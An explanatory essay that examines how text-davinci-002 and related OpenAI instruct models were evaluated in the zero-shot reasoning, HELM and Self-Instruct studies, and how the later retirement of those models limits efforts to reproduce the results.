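"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tested 17 models on 12 datasets but used text-davinci-002 for most of the work, mainly in April and May 2022. The table gives text-davinci-002's accuracy on two sets of arithmetic word problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer cue only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
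| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The wording mattered a lot. On MultiArith, "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing.

Outside arithmetic, the results were more mixed. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the answer cue had caused the low starting score. With the plainer cue "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the extra sentence and 52.3% with it. On MultiArith and GSM8K, the extra sentence improved accuracy with either cue.

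Kojima and colleagues apparently did not know that text-davinci-002 had a new base model. In a footnote, they say that it differed from the 001 models in its fine-tuning data, which OpenAI had collected from the API up to June 2021 rather than October 2019. The October 2019 date can't be right, because the API did not open until June 2020. Both dates probably refer to the base models' training text.

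The mistake affects what they could conclude about model size. They found that step-by-step prompting worked only in large models, and one of their curves ran from text-ada-001 through text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 to text-davinci-002. The last model was bigger than the others, but it also came from a base model trained on much more code, which may itself help with reasoning. Their results for three sizes of Google's PaLM are better evidence that size matters.

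They acknowledged that OpenAI had published little about its training data, but cited the InstructGPT paper's appendices as confirmation that the data was not specially designed for multi-step reasoning. Those appendices describe the data for the paper's research models. OpenAI's labelers could have written many step-by-step solutions for text-davinci-002 without anyone outside the company knowing.

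The main finding holds despite this problem. The same sentence raised the largest PaLM model's score from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Kojima and colleagues also report large gains for the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training. The effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's instruct data, though that data may have made the effect larger in text-davinci-002.

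### Stanford's HELM evaluation

Until late 2022, developers tested their models on such different tasks that the models were hard to compare. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 42 scenarios, such as answering questions about a passage or summarizing news. Every model got the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. The project took more than 17 million queries. Those to text-davinci-002 alone cost $9,337 at OpenAI's prices, although the companies supplied free credits.

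text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall. When Liang and colleagues compared models two at a time on each of the 16 core scenarios, it won more than 90% of its comparisons. On TruthfulQA it scored 62.0%, far ahead of the 36.2% for the runner-up, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. It had weak spots too. On one task, deciding which studies belonged in a systematic review, it scored 40.8%, while several other models scored 97.5%.

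Liang and colleagues took these results as a sign that instruction training brings broad benefits. They tested only two large instruction-trained models, text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's. Anthropic's model ranked third in accuracy, behind a second-place model ten times its size.

This inference is weak for text-davinci-002. To measure the effect of instruction training, they needed to compare the model with its base model, code-davinci-002, but they ran code-davinci-002 on only a few scenarios, with less than a tenth as many queries. They did not test text-davinci-001. On the reasoning tests run on both models, the base model scored higher, with 52.1% on GSM8K against 35.0% for text-davinci-002. The five worked examples also left less for instruction training to add, as in Ye and colleagues' tests. Much of text-davinci-002's lead probably came from its base model.

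Liang and colleagues also could not check whether OpenAI had trained the model on any of the test questions. They marked the cases developers had disclosed, but warned that they knew little about the rest.

HELM's documentation now includes some of what OpenAI disclosed. *Models*, a list published by CRFM, the Stanford center that runs HELM, gives text-davinci-002 as a derivative of code-davinci-002. It still describes the training as fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations, omitting the top-rated model outputs that were also used.

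### Self-Instruct

*Self-Instruct* used text-davinci-001 as the standard to match. The researchers tested whether GPT-3 could learn to follow instructions from data it had generated itself, with very little human writing. They wrote 175 starting tasks, then prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two by the model, to generate more. They discarded new instructions that were too similar to existing ones and had GPT-3 write inputs and answers for the rest.

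This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that only 54% were valid in every part. The team then fine-tuned davinci on the data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

They tested the result on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of existing research tasks. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of a reference answer.

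| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own generated data | 39.9 |
| text-davinci-001 | 40.8 |

GPT-3's very low score makes the gain look more impressive than it is. The model usually wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so much of the 33-point improvement may have come from learning to answer and then stop. Fine-tuning on T0's data did almost as well.

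Human ratings separated the models better. The researchers wrote 252 new instructions for practical uses such as email and programming, and did the rating themselves. The self-trained model gave acceptable responses only 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001, and it easily beat the model trained on T0's data.

*Self-Instruct* used text-davinci-001 as a baseline because its researchers thought OpenAI had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which was close to their own method. They were only partly right, because FeedME also used top-rated model outputs, and this makes the near-tie harder to interpret. *Self-Instruct* presents its method as a cheap substitute for human annotation, but nobody can work out how much labor it saved without knowing how many answers OpenAI's labelers wrote or rated.

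"Self-Instruct: Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions" left text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 out of its Super-NaturalInstructions test because OpenAI had trained them on recent customer data that probably included the test questions. The older text-davinci-001 was a safer choice, but the collection consists of older tasks, so its training data could also have included some of them.

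Better answers would have helped the self-trained model. When the researchers had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 again, its human-evaluation result improved by 10%. They also suggested having people or a reward model select the best generated answers, and OpenAI had already used people to do this with FeedME.

### The shutdown

On 6 July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire its older completion models, including davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, on 4 January 2024. These models took a single block of text, while the newer chat interface separated a developer's instructions from a user's messages. After four months, the chat interface accounted for 97% of GPT usage on the API. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on chat and make better use of its computing capacity.

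In a forum thread, *Old models are already gone*, a user who still needed GPT-3 for documentation tests complained that the models had disappeared before the announced date. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, let customers who had set up the older models before the July announcement keep using them until 14 June 2024, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. Microsoft lists davinci and text-curie-001 among the models it retired that day.

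It is less clear when code-davinci-002 became unavailable. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model's shutdown date as 23 March 2023 under Codex models and 4 January 2024 under base models.

### The replacement models

OpenAI told customers of every instruct model to switch to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI called it a "drop-in replacement" because it worked with the same interface, but it was a new model. In July 2023, OpenAI said it was training the model similarly to text-davinci-003, which suggests PPO with reward models instead of FeedME. The launch email, reproduced in Durner's *OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Instruct Model Announcement*, more vaguely compares the training to that of the "text-davinci series", whose members OpenAI had trained in two different ways.

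The new model may also have split text into tokens differently. Durner points out that OpenAI used one tokenizer for text-davinci-003 and another for its newer models, and advises developers to check. A new tokenizer would make janus's experiments harder to repeat, because they relied on the probabilities of individual tokens.

davinci-002, the replacement for davinci and curie, is easy to mistake for text-davinci-002. A researcher who used it to repeat Kojima and colleagues' experiment would be testing a model with no instruction training.

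| Model | Instruction training | Price per million tokens | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | $20 | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Similar to text-davinci-003's | $1.50 for input, $2 for output | 28 September 2026 |
| davinci-002 | None | $2 | 28 September 2026 |

OpenAI's pages for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and davinci-002 list prices about a tenth of those of the older models. The replacements may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may just have found cheaper ways to run them.

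OpenAI said that programs requesting davinci would automatically get davinci-002 from January 2024, so a researcher who ran an old GPT-3 script after that date could have collected results from a different model without noticing. Programs that requested text-davinci-002 needed a manual change, so their users were more likely to notice.

The replacements have almost certainly been shut down too. OpenAI scheduled both for shutdown on 28 September 2026, and customers' fine-tuned versions of davinci-002 for 23 October. By mid-November, its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included them. OpenAI had recommended gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-mini as successors, but gpt-5-mini is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

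### What researchers can no longer repeat

OpenAI does not appear to have released the weights (the learned parameters) of any of the original instruct models, so nobody outside the company can run them. Ten of the other models in HELM, including Meta's OPT and the BigScience project's BLOOM, had downloadable weights, so researchers who kept a copy can still repeat HELM's tests on those models or run new ones.

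For the OpenAI models, what researchers can still check depends on what each team saved. Liang and colleagues published every prompt and completion, so others can still rescore text-davinci-002's answers or look for grading errors, but they can't run new prompts on it. Kojima and colleagues published their prompts, which anyone can try on a current model. That would show whether the technique still works, but it wouldn't verify the 2022 figures.

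*Self-Instruct* compared text-davinci-001 with a model the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's original service. In January 2024, OpenAI shut down both, along with the other models customers had fine-tuned through that service. The researchers released their generated data, so others can train a different model on it.

Some useful experiments are now impossible because nobody ran them in time. For example, researchers can no longer check whether code-davinci-002 needed the cue "Answer:" as much as davinci did. That comparison would have helped show how much of text-davinci-002's ability to follow instructions came from FeedME.

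Liang and colleagues had warned that companies might change or retire the models in their study. They recorded when they ran their queries and criticized companies' uneven disclosure of version changes. They also called on researchers to track such changes over time and on the field to develop standards for research access. These measures would make it clearer which model produced a result, but repeating the result would still require continued access to that model.

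Customers made similar requests about later models on the OpenAI Developer Forum in 2026. One was looking for archived outputs and logs from a retired version of GPT-3.5, and another asked OpenAI to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down. OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it does not mention the instruct models or offer special terms for research.

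Releasing the weights would solve the problem most completely. OpenAI originally worried that people would misuse downloaded models, but that is a much weaker reason to withhold a 2022 model now that people can download far more capable ones.
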